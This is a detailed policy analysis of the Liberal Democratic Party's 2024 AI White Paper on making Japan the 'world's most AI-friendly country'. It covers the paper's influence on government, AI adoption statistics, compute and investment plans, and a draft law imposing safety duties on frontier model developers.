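# Japan's LDP AI White Paper 2024 and the goal of the "world's most AI-friendly country"

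## Who wrote the white paper and what "AI-friendly" means in it

The Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), then Japan's main governing party, published *AI White Paper 2024: New Strategies in Stage II* on 11 April 2024. The party's Project Team on the Evolution and Implementation of AIs, chaired by House of Representatives member Masaaki Taira, wrote it. The subtitle includes the goal of making Japan the world's most AI-friendly country. The Japanese original, *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024* (2024), is 17 pages long, excluding appendices. In one chapter, the team proposes strengthening the economy through wider use of AI, more research and more computing capacity, and in another it proposes voluntary rules, with a minimal law for the riskiest models. The slogan now appears in the title of the first chapter of the Cabinet Office of Japan's *AI Basic Plan* (2026).

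The LDP's white paper is a list of requests from a party to a government. It binds nobody, and the requests have no force until a ministry, the cabinet or the Diet (Japan's parliament) acts on them. *Can Japan Become the 'World's Most AI-friendly Country'?* (2024), an article in The Diplomat by three researchers at RMIT University in Melbourne, mistakenly calls it the government's second AI white paper. The mistake is easy to make because Japanese ministries publish white papers too, such as the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' official report, *2025 White Paper on Information and Communications in Japan* (2025).

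### How a party proposal reaches the ministries

The project team sits under the LDP's Headquarters for the Promotion of Digital Society, led by Takuya Hirai, which in turn sits under the party's Policy Research Council. By custom, the cabinet has long cleared its bills with the council before sending them to the Diet, so ministries have good reason to read what the council's teams produce. On 21 May 2024, six weeks after the AI paper, the headquarters included a summary of it in the Liberal Democratic Party's *デジタル・ニッポン 2024* (2024), a wider set of digital proposals that also covered disaster response and cybersecurity.

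There is a shorter route. Taira's team took its first white paper, of April 2023, straight to Fumio Kishida, who was both prime minister and president of the LDP. nishio, in *AI web3 White Paper*, reposts the party's news item on the visit, which took place on 9 May 2023. Two days later the government's AI Strategy Council, a panel of outside experts, met for the first time with Kishida in attendance. (Officials must have been preparing the council before the visit, so the dates alone don't prove that the party caused it.)

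Some people worked with both the government's AI Strategy Council and the party's team. The minutes of the council's first meeting, the Cabinet Office of Japan's *第1回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), list Yutaka Matsuo, a professor at the University of Tokyo, as chair and the lawyer Jun Okada as a member. Matsuo spoke to the party's team twice in the following year, and Okada was one of five volunteers who drafted an outline law for the team.

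The party's and the government's texts are also similar. The Cabinet Office of Japan's *統合インノベーション戦略 2024 AI パート 抜粋* (2024), the AI part of the government's innovation strategy for 2024, promises more high-quality Japanese-language data and computing resources that a wide range of developers can use, much as the white paper does. Both list the same kinds of model improvement in the same order: efficiency, accuracy, multimodality and lower risk. It is harder to tell who borrowed from whom. Central government bodies briefed the party's team at 14 of its 33 sessions, so some of the party's advice may well have started as a ministry's plan.

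### The 2023 advice and what became of it

Ichikawa (2025), in *Japan's AI Governance Strategy*, recounts that Japan had been drawing up AI strategies to promote innovation since the mid-2010s, led by its economy ministry. The Liberal Democratic Party team therefore overstates things when it calls its first white paper, from 2023, the Big Bang of Japanese AI. The paper added a quick response to ChatGPT. In it, the team called for a new national strategy with a central body to steer it and for stronger foundations for AI development, and asked the government to consider legal regulation.

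A year later the team wrote that most of this advice had become reality, but only some of its examples were finished. The government had created the AI Strategy Council and an AI Strategy Team of officials. It had, in the team's words, started work on computing resources, training data and model development. The first edition of the AI Guidelines for Business, the government's voluntary guidelines for companies that develop, provide or use AI, was not yet out. The team does not match recommendations to outcomes one by one, so a reader cannot check "most". A softer version, that the advice has "largely been realized" or is under way, fits the examples better. It appears in the English summary slides, the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2024* (2024), and in a chart in the Japanese original.

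The team's proudest example is the Hiroshima AI Process. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute (2025), Kishida proposed it in May 2023, while Japan held the presidency of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies. He wanted the group to work out international rules on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The process produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for advanced AI, and the G7 agreed on an overall policy framework in December 2023. MEXT (2024), Japan's education and science ministry, credits the country with a leading role in compiling the documents. Under them, each government can choose whether to enforce the code by law or rely on self-regulation. Japan chose guidelines, and the white paper's own approach to safety starts from that choice.

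The party has a more specific claim to credit for Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI), which works on how to evaluate the safety of AI. On 14 December 2023 the digital headquarters issued an urgent recommendation, the Liberal Democratic Party's *AIの安全性確保と活用促進に関する緊急提言* (2023), which the project team counts as its own. In it, the headquarters asked the government to set up a cross-ministry safety institute without delay, with experts in national security, cybersecurity and AI, and to link it with the British and American institutes. It also asked for domestic guidelines and for work towards legislation to ensure compliance with them. Kishida attended the AI Strategy Council's seventh meeting a week later, on 21 December, according to the minutes, the Cabinet Office of Japan's *第７回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023). AISI opened in February 2024.

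In a later paper, the Cabinet Office of Japan traces AISI to an instruction Kishida gave in connection with that meeting, and before that to the British AI safety summit of November 2023, around which Britain and the United States had set up their own institutes. The idea was therefore already circulating when the party recommended it, so the recommendation may have sped up the decision but is unlikely to have been the only cause. The same Cabinet Office paper shows how directly party advice can reach the government. It prints an instruction from a later prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, to strengthen AISI, and directly beneath it extracts from an LDP subcommittee's request for the same thing, *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025).

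### Whom the team heard

The team says it had frank exchanges with more than 80 experts in the year before the 2024 paper. Appendix 1 of the Liberal Democratic Party's original lists the 33 sessions, held from 10 April 2023 to 21 March 2024. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman spoke first, on uses of ChatGPT and other AI. Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang presented the chipmaker's AI strategy on 4 December 2023. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal helped develop modern neural networks and is prominent in debates about AI risk. He joined Matsuo on 7 March 2024 for a session on government policy for advanced AI systems.

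Most of the rest is less glamorous but probably more informative about the paper. It includes Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud arm and IBM, as well as the Japanese firms NTT, SoftBank and NEC. Banks and insurers described how they use AI. Representatives of the cities of Yokosuka and Osaka and the small town of Nishikawa spoke about AI in local government, and researchers from national laboratories covered language models and supercomputers. The sessions on safety covered disinformation, third-party certification, foreign regulation and the outline law.

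The list includes no trade union, consumer organisation, or association of writers or artists, although the team names job losses and copyright infringement among its concerns. It heard from the government's Agency for Cultural Affairs on copyright. The team stresses dialogue with diverse stakeholders, but the list suggests it heard mostly from people who build, buy or regulate AI. That matters because "AI-friendly" can be interpreted in many ways, and a session with illustrators might have produced a different idea of what it requires.

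### The Stage II argument

The Liberal Democratic Party team calls the period from April 2024 onwards Stage II. Its argument for a new stage begins with the changes of the previous year, which it says nobody had predicted a year earlier. Large American companies had pushed ahead with foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. Japan and other countries were trying to enter the field with smaller models or combinations of several models. Open-source AI had made development possible for almost anyone, and systems had moved beyond text to images, sound and program code. Worries about fraud, false information and leaks of personal data had also grown.

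The AI White Paper 2024 infers from the past year's changes that the scene will be just as unfamiliar a year from now. It adds that technology, services and regulation may all change even faster than before, because more people now develop and use AI. The first claim extrapolates from a single, though remarkable, year, and the second is stated only as a possibility. Neither gives an end date for Stage II or a way to tell when it has ended.

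Because of this uncertainty, the team advises companies, universities and public bodies to prepare several scenarios at times, so that they can respond quickly to whichever comes about, and to be willing to rethink their whole approach. They should still forecast as accurately as they can, but without staking everything on the forecast. The team describes the right attitude as making change an ally.

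The advice is sensible, but the team doesn't fully follow it. The paper contains no scenarios. It proposes data centres and a new supercomputer, which take years to build, and its case for infrastructure relies on a forecast of demand for servers and storage up to 2030. This doesn't flatly contradict the advice, because demand for hardware may be easier to predict than what AI will be able to do. But the paper doesn't explain how Japan should change course if, say, good models came to need far less computing power.

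The team applies the same premise to rules. A rigid system would lag behind the technology, so regulation should be based on soft law, guidelines that businesses follow voluntarily. Hard law, duties that the state can enforce, should be kept to the minimum that very large risks require. *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (Tonomura, Okada and colleagues, 2024), the outline by Okada and the other volunteers, concerns frontier models, the most capable foundation models of their time.

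The team then links the two halves of the strategy by claiming that safety and competitiveness reinforce each other. It argues that a safe environment makes organisations readier to adopt AI and to do research on it. It also argues that wider use generates data and investment for further research, which yields techniques that make AI safer. This is plausible in part, since the team lists fear of risks and of breaking rules among the obstacles to adoption, and clear rules could ease both. The argument is weakest where the two aims conflict, for instance when a safety test delays a product that a foreign rival is already selling. The team treats such cases as a matter of balance but does not explain how to strike it.

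### Three descriptions of the goal

The Liberal Democratic Party team describes an AI-friendly country three times, in slightly different words. The table gives an English paraphrase of the Japanese and, in the last column, the kind of evidence each description would require.

| Place in the paper | Description of the goal | Evidence it would call for |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter 1, argument | The country with the best understanding of AI, where AI is easiest to implement | Public knowledge and attitudes; the time, cost and legal obstacles that an adopter faces |
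| Chapter 1, recommendations | The same, but easiest for research and development as well as implementation | The above, plus researchers' access to computing power, data and money |
| Chapter 3, on safety | The country with the most reasonable balance between discipline and the promotion of innovation | Harms and innovation weighed together, in Japan and elsewhere |

The second description has a different meaning in English. The Japanese word is *shiyasui*, "easy to do", but the English translation refers to the most active research and implementation. The article in The Diplomat builds on that translation, reporting a call for the world's most active research and development ecosystem. The difference matters because a government could make research and implementation easy through permissive rules and cheap computing, yet few firms might do either.

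"Understanding" is also ambiguous, because the Japanese phrase *rikai ga aru* can describe someone who knows a subject or someone who is sympathetic to it. Countries could rank quite differently in a test of knowledge than in a survey of goodwill.

The team's purpose in setting the goal is to minimise the risks to citizens and maximise *rieki*, a word that can mean "profits" or "benefits". The English translation uses "profits", which makes the aim sound like company earnings. "Benefits" fits the context better because the outline law in the appendix uses *rieki* for what society gains from the sound development of AI. The article in The Diplomat uses "profits" in one paragraph and "benefits" in another.

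The third description is the hardest to test, because people who agree on the facts can still disagree about what balance is reasonable. The team names one measurable consequence, that such a country would draw talent and investment from around the world, but gives no figure for it.

The paper has no measure for any of the three. "World's most" is a claim about rank, yet the team names no index, starting position, target or deadline. Its parent headquarters did use a ranking six weeks later, when Hirai's preface to the Liberal Democratic Party's wider digital proposals began with Japan's fall to 32nd place in digital competitiveness.

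The lack of a definition matters because the available evidence points both ways. The Diplomat presents Japan as a leader in deployment, citing a report in which 82 percent of Japanese businesses had full or partial AI projects or pilots, against 61 percent in the United States. But the Japanese government says it legislated on AI in 2025 partly because Japan is behind in developing and using it, according to the Cabinet Office's summary of the law, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（AI法）の概要*. Both statements may be true, since a count that includes pilots can be high while regular use stays low. Which of them bears on whether Japan is AI-friendly depends on what the term means, and the team never settled that.

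## The proposals on AI use, talent, computing power and investment

The economic half of the strategy, in Chapter 2 of the white paper, relies on a loop between AI use and research. Organisations that use AI collect data, learn what they need from the technology and invest more in it. Researchers use the data, knowledge and money to build more convenient tools, which lead to more use. Computing and communications infrastructure supports both, so the Liberal Democratic Party team wants the state and business to work on use, research and infrastructure together.

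The team also says that without the research part, Japan would adopt AI late, lose ground in industries where it is strong, miss the market for AI services and rely on systems whose risks it couldn't examine. The cabinet makes a similar argument in its first national AI plan, the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), which calls slow adoption a major bottleneck for AI development in Japan.

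None of the chapter's recommendations has a budget, a headcount or a numerical target, so anyone judging the results has to use benchmarks from later government documents and surveys.

### Where the loop could break

The weakest link in the loop is between AI use and Japanese research. A Japanese insurer that pays for an American model adds to an American company's revenue and perhaps, depending on the contract, to its data. Use in Japan could double without any of the proceeds reaching a Japanese laboratory. AI White Paper 2024 warns against relying too heavily on foreign suppliers for computing, but it doesn't estimate how much Japanese use runs on foreign models or discuss how that share would affect the loop.

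The loop can still work for applications built on top of a model. A firm keeps its own records of loans, repairs or diagnoses no matter who built the underlying model, and a Japanese developer can use those records to build a specialised tool. Cabinet Office slides from July 2026 describe one example, a system that MUFG Bank and the startup Sakana AI have developed for lending to Japanese companies. It drafts approval documents and runs financial simulations, and the partners are testing it on real cases.

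The government and the party have both moved towards this version. The Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) concentrates on "vertical AI", built for a single industry or task, and "physical AI", which controls robots and other machines. The Liberal Democratic Party's successor paper, *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026), treats domestic production as a means rather than an end, and accepts using the world's best technology outside strategic fields such as defence.

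Specialised AI tools need specialised data. In the 2026 paper, the party concedes that data from factory floors is scattered across companies, and that worries about privacy law and trade secrets discourage firms from using it. In 2024 the team said that people in Japan used chatbots mainly to summarise text and come up with ideas, which produces little data that would help to train a robot.

### Getting officials, firms and the public to use AI

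The team says organisations hold back from using AI because they fear its risks and fear breaking rules, don't know what it can do, aren't organised to introduce it, and find the services inadequate. The team worries that Japan will adopt AI late, as it did cloud computing.

The AI White Paper 2024 recommends new guidelines on AI for ministries, including on handling confidential information, and a stronger team to spread good examples among central and local government. It calls on companies to appoint chief AI officers to lead adoption, and on the government to encourage this through an official rating of listed firms' digital efforts. The government would also clarify how the rules on personal data, copyright, medicine and legal services apply to AI, and answer companies' questions quickly. Small firms would be able to spend an existing IT subsidy on AI. The paper also supports the "innovation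 box", a tax break on income from sources that include AI software.

The most visible result is GENAI, a platform led by the Digital Agency that gives government officials access to generative AI. According to the Cabinet Office, 180,000 government employees are taking part, more than in any other such project in Japan's public sector. The second plan provides for adding AI agents, which carry out tasks with less supervision, and for an open-source version of the platform to help local governments. It also promises rules for public bodies that introduce agents, an issue the AI White Paper 2024 didn't raise when it asked for guidelines on confidential data. The number of participants doesn't show how often officials use GENAI or what they gain from it.

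For small firms, both basic plans list "Digitization/AI Introduction Subsidies", which is close to what the team requested. The team had also asked for clearer rules on personal data, but a 2026 amendment to the privacy law changes the rules themselves. It lets organisations pass personal data to others without the person's consent if the recipient uses it only for AI development or similar work that counts as compiling statistics, and it adds penalties for breaking the conditions. The chief AI officer appears in neither plan. The paper had little influence on the tax break, which the Diet had already passed in March 2024, to apply from April 2025.

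### How far use has grown

When the government made its case for an AI law, the Cabinet Office cited a survey in which 9% of individuals and 47% of firms in Japan used generative AI. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications has repeated the survey each year. The Cabinet Office slides give these results for the first two rounds:

| Use of generative AI | Japan | Germany | United States | China |
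|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, 2023 | 9.1% | 34.6% | 46.3% | 56.3% |
| Individuals, 2024 | 26.7% | 59.2% | 68.8% | 81.2% |
| Firms, 2023 | 46.8% | 72.7% | 84.7% | 84.4% |
| Firms, 2024 | 55.2% | 90.3% | 90.6% | 95.8% |

The share of individuals in Japan who had used generative AI almost tripled in a year, but the gap with the United States grew from 37 to 42 percentage points. Japan did much better in the third round, when 58.8% of individuals had used generative AI, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' 2026 white paper. Among firms the figure reached 86.4%, according to MLex's *Japan's AI adoption improves, but remains behind peers* (2026).

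The ministry's figure for individuals counts anyone who has ever used such a service, so neither it nor the 9% in the government's original case measures regular use. The article *生成 AI利用者この 1年で倍増 中国、米国、ドイツとの差依然大* (2026) adds that the ministry surveyed 1,236 people in Japan online in January and February 2026. The survey excluded people aged 70 or over and, for the first time, included people aged 15 to 19. Without those teenagers the rate is 52.2%, still about double the year before. The gap with the other three countries has narrowed considerably but remains large among people over 30, and Japanese users mostly use text services.

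The Cabinet Office slides cite Microsoft's estimates of everyday AI use across whole populations in early 2026, which put Japan at 22.5%, 48th in the world. The United States is at 31.3%, and China, which leads the ministry's surveys, is at 16.4%. Japan had the third-fastest growth since the first half of 2025. Both sources support the claim that use in Japan is rising quickly, but their figures for China differ too much to conclude safely that Japan is behind it.

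In a draft of the first basic plan, the government aimed to raise public use of AI to 50% and eventually to 80%, as Jiji Press' *Japan Aims to Raise Public AI Use to 80 Pct* reported in December 2025. Kyodo News' *Japan aims to raise usage of AI to 80% to catch up* (2025) gave the starting point as around 25% in fiscal 2024. The plan that the cabinet adopted on 23 December contains neither target, only a promise of "appropriate benchmarks". If the targets were based on the ministry's survey, as the starting point suggests, Japan passed 50% within about two months. The second plan, of July 2026, sets the goal of a society in which almost all citizens use AI routinely, but gives no percentage or date.

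Use rose steeply in all four countries between the first two surveys, so a good part of this growth must come from something they share, most likely better and more familiar products, rather than from Japanese policy. The Cabinet Office links the spread of practical uses in Japan to a leap in the performance of language models in Japanese. This supports the part of the loop in which better tools lead to more use, but it doesn't show that Japanese researchers built the tools.

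In the survey, 40.4% of people in Japan who didn't use generative AI in 2024 said they had no need for it, and 38.6% said they didn't know how to use it. Fewer than one in twenty mentioned cost, or worries about leaks and safety. This suggests that the team's proposals on sharing examples and teaching skills are more promising for individuals than subsidies and clearer rules, though those may well help companies.

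The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications found that 68.9% of firms in its 2025 survey had a policy of using generative AI, at least in some areas, up from 49.7% a year earlier. A larger share, 86.4%, reported using it. The two questions may not cover quite the same firms, but the difference suggests that many workplaces started using generative AI before management had made a decision about it. The team had proposed the chief AI officer for a situation much like this one.

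### Data, researchers and robots

The research proposals address shortages of computing power and good Japanese-language data. The Liberal Democratic Party team wants the state to expand a collection of high-quality Japanese text from the web and give suitable developers access to it. It also wants a permanent scheme for supplying data held by public bodies, and examples of how AI developers can pay private owners for their data. It wants Japan to try to catch up in large general models while also working on smaller ones, and to concentrate on fields where the country is already strong, such as cars, robots and materials.

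Much of this was in progress before the white paper appeared. Its appendix shows that the economy ministry briefed the team on support for model development on 17 November 2023, and that the Cabinet Office presented an action plan on training data five days later. On 26 January 2024 the communications ministry explained how it would provide language data held by NICT, the national institute for communications research. The economy ministry's GENIAC programme for building foundation models began its first round, with ten projects, in February 2024, and a second round of twenty followed in October. The white paper may have helped to keep such programmes funded.

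The team asked for a dedicated support programme for startups. Both basic plans promise support for startups with innovative AI technology but do not specify its size or form.

The proposals on talent are more specific. Young researchers and postdoctoral staff should get enough financial support to concentrate on their work, and Japan should train and support leading researchers who can attract talent from abroad. The team also asked for a way to pay for cloud computing across financial years, because research budgets are annual but a project may need to rent computing continuously for several years. The second basic plan addresses part of this problem by promising researchers faster access to computing, standard terms of use and easier contracts. It also describes five kinds of AI professional the country needs, but gives no number for each.

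"AI for Science", the use of AI to speed up research in fields such as drug discovery and materials, has advanced furthest as a policy. The team asked for faster work with the United States and other partners. Since then the government has written a strategic policy for it and made it one of three pillars of AI development in the second plan, alongside vertical AI and physical AI. Robots have a separate strategy, dated 26 March 2026. In 2024 the team wanted robots that could adapt to changing surroundings and relieve Japan's labour shortage, and the government now also cites the shortage. These are still plans, and the party's 2026 paper lists foundation models for robots, suitable training data and rules on liability as unsolved problems.

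### Computing and electricity

The AI White Paper 2024 argues that building data centres in Japan would keep important data safer, give nearby users faster responses, and make supply more secure in an emergency. It bases its economic case on a forecast that demand for servers and storage in Japan will grow by 15.8% a year until 2030, compared with 12.9% worldwide, and reach about 1 trillion yen in that year alone.

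Demand is forecast to grow 15.8% a year in Japan, doubling in a little under five years, and 12.9% a year worldwide, doubling in a little under six. Japan's share of world demand would therefore grow by only about a sixth from 2024 to 2030. The forecast does not cover who will own the machines, and a data centre near Tokyo may run American software on American chips.

The team wants the government to expand and upgrade the AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure (ABCI), a state-funded computing service for AI research. It also wants work to begin on a successor to Japan's flagship supercomputer, Fugaku, which has traditionally been used for simulation. The successor would be good at both simulation and AI. Both requests probably came at least partly from the people who run the machines. On 1 March 2024, six weeks before publication, the team heard from Junichi Tsujii of the National Institute of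 Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, which operates ABCI, and Satoshi Matsuoka, head of the computing centre that operates Fugaku.

The institute opened a much larger third version of ABCI in January 2025, nine months after the white paper. That is very little time to plan, buy and install such a system, so the project almost certainly predates the paper. The Fugaku successor is still in development. A Cabinet Office outline of the first basic plan, issued in November 2025, calls it FugakuNEXT, and the second plan lists its "development and establishment" as work for the education and science ministry. The second plan also promises more shared computing for researchers. *AI White Paper 2.0* counts the "large-scale securing of compute resources" among the party's successes, but the party had already asked for stronger foundations for AI development in 2023, so the 2024 paper deserves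 only part of the credit.

Electricity may be the tighter limit. The AI White Paper 2024 says in an appendix that Japan has too few data centres, too little transmission capacity and high building costs. It asks the government to find ways of supplying enough power quickly and cheaply, especially low-carbon power, but doesn't specify an amount or type of generation. The government has since adopted "Watt-Bit Collaboration", the joint planning of power and communications networks. It also intends to steer data centres to suitable places through special areas linked to its programme for cutting fossil fuel use, and to revise its forecasts of electricity demand regularly. The policy has become more concrete, but the basic plans still include no estimate of how much power AI will need.

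### Public money and private money

In a single sentence on investment, the white paper proposes that the government offer financial and other support for data centres and similar infrastructure to attract the private investment they need. The Cabinet Office put Japan's private investment in AI in 2023 at about $0.7 billion, twelfth in the world, compared with $67.2 billion in the United States and $3.8 billion in Britain.

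Later proposals include amounts, several of them about 1 trillion yen. In the draft basic plan, the government wanted to attract about 1 trillion yen of private investment, or $6.4 billion at the exchange rate in the Kyodo News report. Çelebi (2025), in *Japan's $6 billion bet on domestic foundational AI*, reported that the state would give roughly 1 trillion yen to a new company building a large Japanese model, with SoftBank among its ten or so founders. In April 2026 the party proposed investing 1 trillion yen and training 3,000 experts, according to Asia Business Daily's *LDP to Invest 1 Trillion Yen in AI Development Over 5 Years*. These sums are easy to confuse with one another and with the 2024 forecast.

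| Where 1 trillion yen appears | What it refers to | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| White paper, April 2024 | Demand for servers and storage in Japan in 2030 | Forecast |
| Draft basic plan, December 2025 | Private investment that the government hoped to attract | Missing from the adopted plan |
| Çelebi, December 2025 | Public money for one new company over five years from fiscal 2026 | Report based on an unnamed source |
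| Asia Business Daily, April 2026 | Investment in AI development over five years | Party proposal |

The party's five-year sum may include the support for the new company or be additional to it. Either way, it would be a clear change from the 2024 paper, which put no price on any of its proposals. It would also put far more weight on a large domestic model than the 2024 paper did, which gave attention to small models and combinations of models.

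Private investment has not caught up. In the second basic plan, the government acknowledges that by 2025 Japan had fallen further behind other growing countries in both private investment and rates of use. Use looks better in the newer survey, but the outlook for investment is less encouraging. The Cabinet Office slides put American private investment at $285.9 billion, more than four times the 2023 figure. For Japan, they cite a forecast by the research firm IDC Japan that investment in data centres will triple, from 0.4 trillion yen in 2024 to 1.2 trillion in 2029. Even then, Japan could have many more data centres but still few companies developing AI to run in them.

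## The safety proposals and the draft law for frontier model developers

In the white paper's safety chapter, the Liberal Democratic Party team lists risks including biased or false output, users who trick a model into ignoring its limits, fraud using fake voices and videos, and malfunctions in finance, medicine and transport. It also mentions dependence on AI and experts' warnings that people might one day lose control of much more general systems. The team leaves most of these risks to voluntary action and keeps new legal duties mainly for developers of the riskiest models, who are the subject of the volunteers' outline law.

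### Voluntary rules and the safety institute

The safety proposals build on the AI Guidelines for Business, under which companies assess and reduce their own risks and each industry adapts the guidelines to its work. The January 2024 draft of the guidelines added requirements for advanced models, broadly in line with the Hiroshima AI Process, according to the law firm newsletter *Publishing of a working draft of a "Basic Law for Promoting Responsible AI"* (Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute, 2024). The draft also called for "agile governance", in which organisations keep revising their controls as technology and society change. The government issued version 1.0 in April 2024 and version 1.1 in March 2025 (Ichikawa, 2025).

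The team wanted AISI's evaluations to include red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It also wanted AISI to write training materials and study third-party certification. The team repeated its 2023 requests for specialist staff and links with institutes abroad, and asked the government to fund AISI adequately.

AISI has since published guides to evaluation and red-teaming, and it leads joint testing in an international network of institutes. But Cabinet Office slides from early 2026 put AISI's staff at 31, including people who also hold posts elsewhere, compared with about 200 or more at its British counterpart. In January 2026 the economy ministry, which oversees AISI jointly with the Digital Agency, conceded in *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026) that weak staffing and funding had left AISI's safety functions inadequate. Prime Minister Takaichi has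 indicated plans to expand it to around 200 people, according to Hogan Lovells' *Post Election Japan*.

The Liberal Democratic Party team went beyond voluntary action on disinformation, asking the government to prepare comprehensive measures by summer 2024, possibly including legal changes. It wanted rules to speed up the removal of illegal posts and make online platforms more open about how they handle them. It also proposed fact-checking, public education and technology to identify AI-generated images and videos. In June 2026, the Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* reported that the government had included support for this technology in a draft revision of the AI Basic Plan.

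For elections, the team relied on companies. It asked them to make the same commitment in Japan that 20 global firms had made in Munich in February 2024, to counter deceptive uses of AI in that year's elections. The team didn't say what should happen if a company declined.

The team welcomed government advisers' decision to clarify how existing copyright law applies to AI without changing it. It asked the government to publicise the advisers' conclusions and encourage developers and rights holders to understand each other. Keeping the law favours developers to some extent, because it already permits certain uses of protected works for machine learning, as Baker McKenzie's *Japan's Principle Code for Generative AI Part 2* points out. An illustrator who objects to a permitted use has to rely on contracts or technical barriers.

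### The argument for a law

The team asks the government for a "minimum necessary" legal framework for AI models with "extremely high risks", based on the thinking in the volunteers' draft. In the opening chapter it says that Japan needs to consider such rules, but in the safety chapter it says that minimal duties on safety and transparency are necessary. It doesn't define an extremely high risk, and the draft law doesn't settle what counts as one, since it would select developers by the scale and purpose of their models.

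The volunteers presented the draft to the team on 16 February 2024. They were four lawyers, Tonomura, Okada, Maruta and Koyano, and Naoto Ikegai, a professor at Hitotsubashi University. At least three of them still had a role in government policy in December 2024. The Cabinet Office's minutes from that month, *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024), list Okada on the AI Strategy Council, and Tonomura and Ikegai on a government study group on AI regulation.

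In February 2024, Sugiyama and Komiya relayed a Nikkei report that the party would ask for a law within the year (*Japan's ruling party pushes for AI legislation within 2024, Nikkei reports*). The white paper, published two months later, contains no such deadline.

The Liberal Democratic Party volunteers argued that Europe, the United States and China were all moving towards binding rules while Japan relied mainly on guidelines. They imagined two things that could go wrong if Japan alone had no law:

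- A company from a country outside frameworks such as the Hiroshima AI Process offers a service in Japan that runs on a frontier model. The Japanese government knows nothing about the model's design, training data or security, so it can't even assess the risk.
- A large American company normally gives Japan some information voluntarily. Then something goes wrong, and the company deals first with the American and European authorities that can compel it to answer. Tokyo learns less, and learns it later, while the harm spreads.

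The comparison with the United States was weak from the start because, as the volunteers acknowledged, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI bound only federal agencies, and the reporting rule they cited was still a proposal. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the second scenario now depends more on Europe, where the EU's AI Act gives regulators powers over developers of large models.

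The draft law would also have done least about the first scenario. A company with no staff or assets in Japan could ignore a Japanese fine, and the outline includes no power to block its service. The law would have had more force in the second scenario, because a large American company has Japanese customers and usually a Japanese office. The government could demand a report after an incident, but the outline does not explicitly require companies to report incidents within a fixed time. Officials would have to hear about an incident before they could ask about it, unless the detailed standards on sharing risk information required prompt notice.

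### One developer under the draft law

An American company might have a large general-purpose model that runs a chatbot in Japan and also powers products made by Japanese software firms. Under the draft law, the state would first name the company a designated developer because its foundation model was of "a certain scale and purpose". The volunteers suggest that this could be judged by the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training, also called weights), the training data, and whether the model is general-purpose. They set no threshold, though Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute reports that they didn't mean to include small models or startups.

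They also left open how the state would find out that a company qualified. It could require developers to notify it, and would then have to decide whether to punish those that didn't. Or it could designate companies unilaterally, but officials might first need powers to investigate, because companies often keep the size of their models secret.

The law's territorial reach was also undecided. One option was to cover only models used in services offered in Japan. This would include the imaginary company. It might also include a foreign developer that had never entered the Japanese market, if a Japanese firm had built its freely downloadable model into a product.

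A designated company would have to set up internal arrangements for seven tasks. The Liberal Democratic Party volunteers took these tasks from voluntary commitments that 15 AI companies made to the US government in 2023, seven companies in July and eight in September. The White House's September announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), lists eight commitments and includes Japan among 20 countries that the administration had consulted.

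| Duty in the draft law | Matching commitment to the White House |
|---|---|
| Test AI in especially high-risk areas for safety, in-house and externally | Test systems internally and externally before release |
| Share information on risks between companies and government | Share it across industry and with governments, civil society and academia |
| Invest in cybersecurity to protect unreleased model weights | Invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insiders, for the same purpose |
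| Have third parties detect and report vulnerabilities | Make it easier for third parties to find and report vulnerabilities |
| Adopt a way of telling users that generative AI is in use | Develop technical means, such as watermarks, of showing that content is AI-generated |
| Publish the AI's capabilities and limitations | Publish these, along with appropriate and inappropriate uses |
| Promote research on the risks of AI to society | Give priority to research on these risks, including bias and threats to privacy |
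| None | Develop AI that helps to address society's greatest challenges |

The volunteers give no reason for leaving out the last commitment. It would be hard to enforce, and a separate part of their outline already makes the state responsible for promoting AI that solves social problems. A smaller difference, in the timing of tests, may matter more. The companies promised the White House that they would test systems before release, but the Japanese duty doesn't specify when testing must happen. A developer could arguably comply by testing a model that was already on sale, unless the detailed standards ruled this out.

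Companies or industry bodies would write and publish those standards, while the state would set duties in general terms. The volunteers call this co-regulation. For the imaginary company, the standards would include how often to run red-team tests and how strong its cybersecurity must be. The volunteers modeled the approach on the technical standards that private bodies write under the EU's AI Act and on an existing Japanese law on transparency in digital platforms. Industry can update such standards faster than the Diet can amend a law.

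A weakness of the outline is that it lets "each business or industry body" write the standards, so a developer could write its own without state approval. The volunteers asked whether other interested parties should help write a code of conduct and whether private bodies should certify developers, but they answered neither question.

The company would then report its compliance regularly to the state or to a third party such as AISI. The state would review the reports, publish its assessment and, in some cases, require corrections. It could also consult outsiders during the review. If the company neglected its duties or had an incident, officials could demand more information and inspect its premises. The volunteers hadn't decided whether the company would also have to publish its own reports.

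All this requires officials who can tell a good safety test from a poor one. Ichikawa writes that only the communications and economy ministries have expertise in AI technologies, and that their expertise is limited. AISI has technical staff, but Hogan Lovells notes that it is an advisory body that issues no fines or approvals. With about 30 people, it could probably read reports from a few developers but would struggle to check them independently.

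Finally, the company could face criminal punishment or surcharges, which are financial penalties imposed by an administrative body. The Liberal Democratic Party volunteers describe the grounds for these penalties in two ways. Their slide about supervision lists breaches of the reporting duty or of an order, while their closing summary, which the white paper reprints, lists breaches of "duties" or orders. If the company ran hardly any safety tests but reported this honestly, the first wording would allow the state to punish it only if it disobeyed an order to improve, while the second could make it liable straight away.

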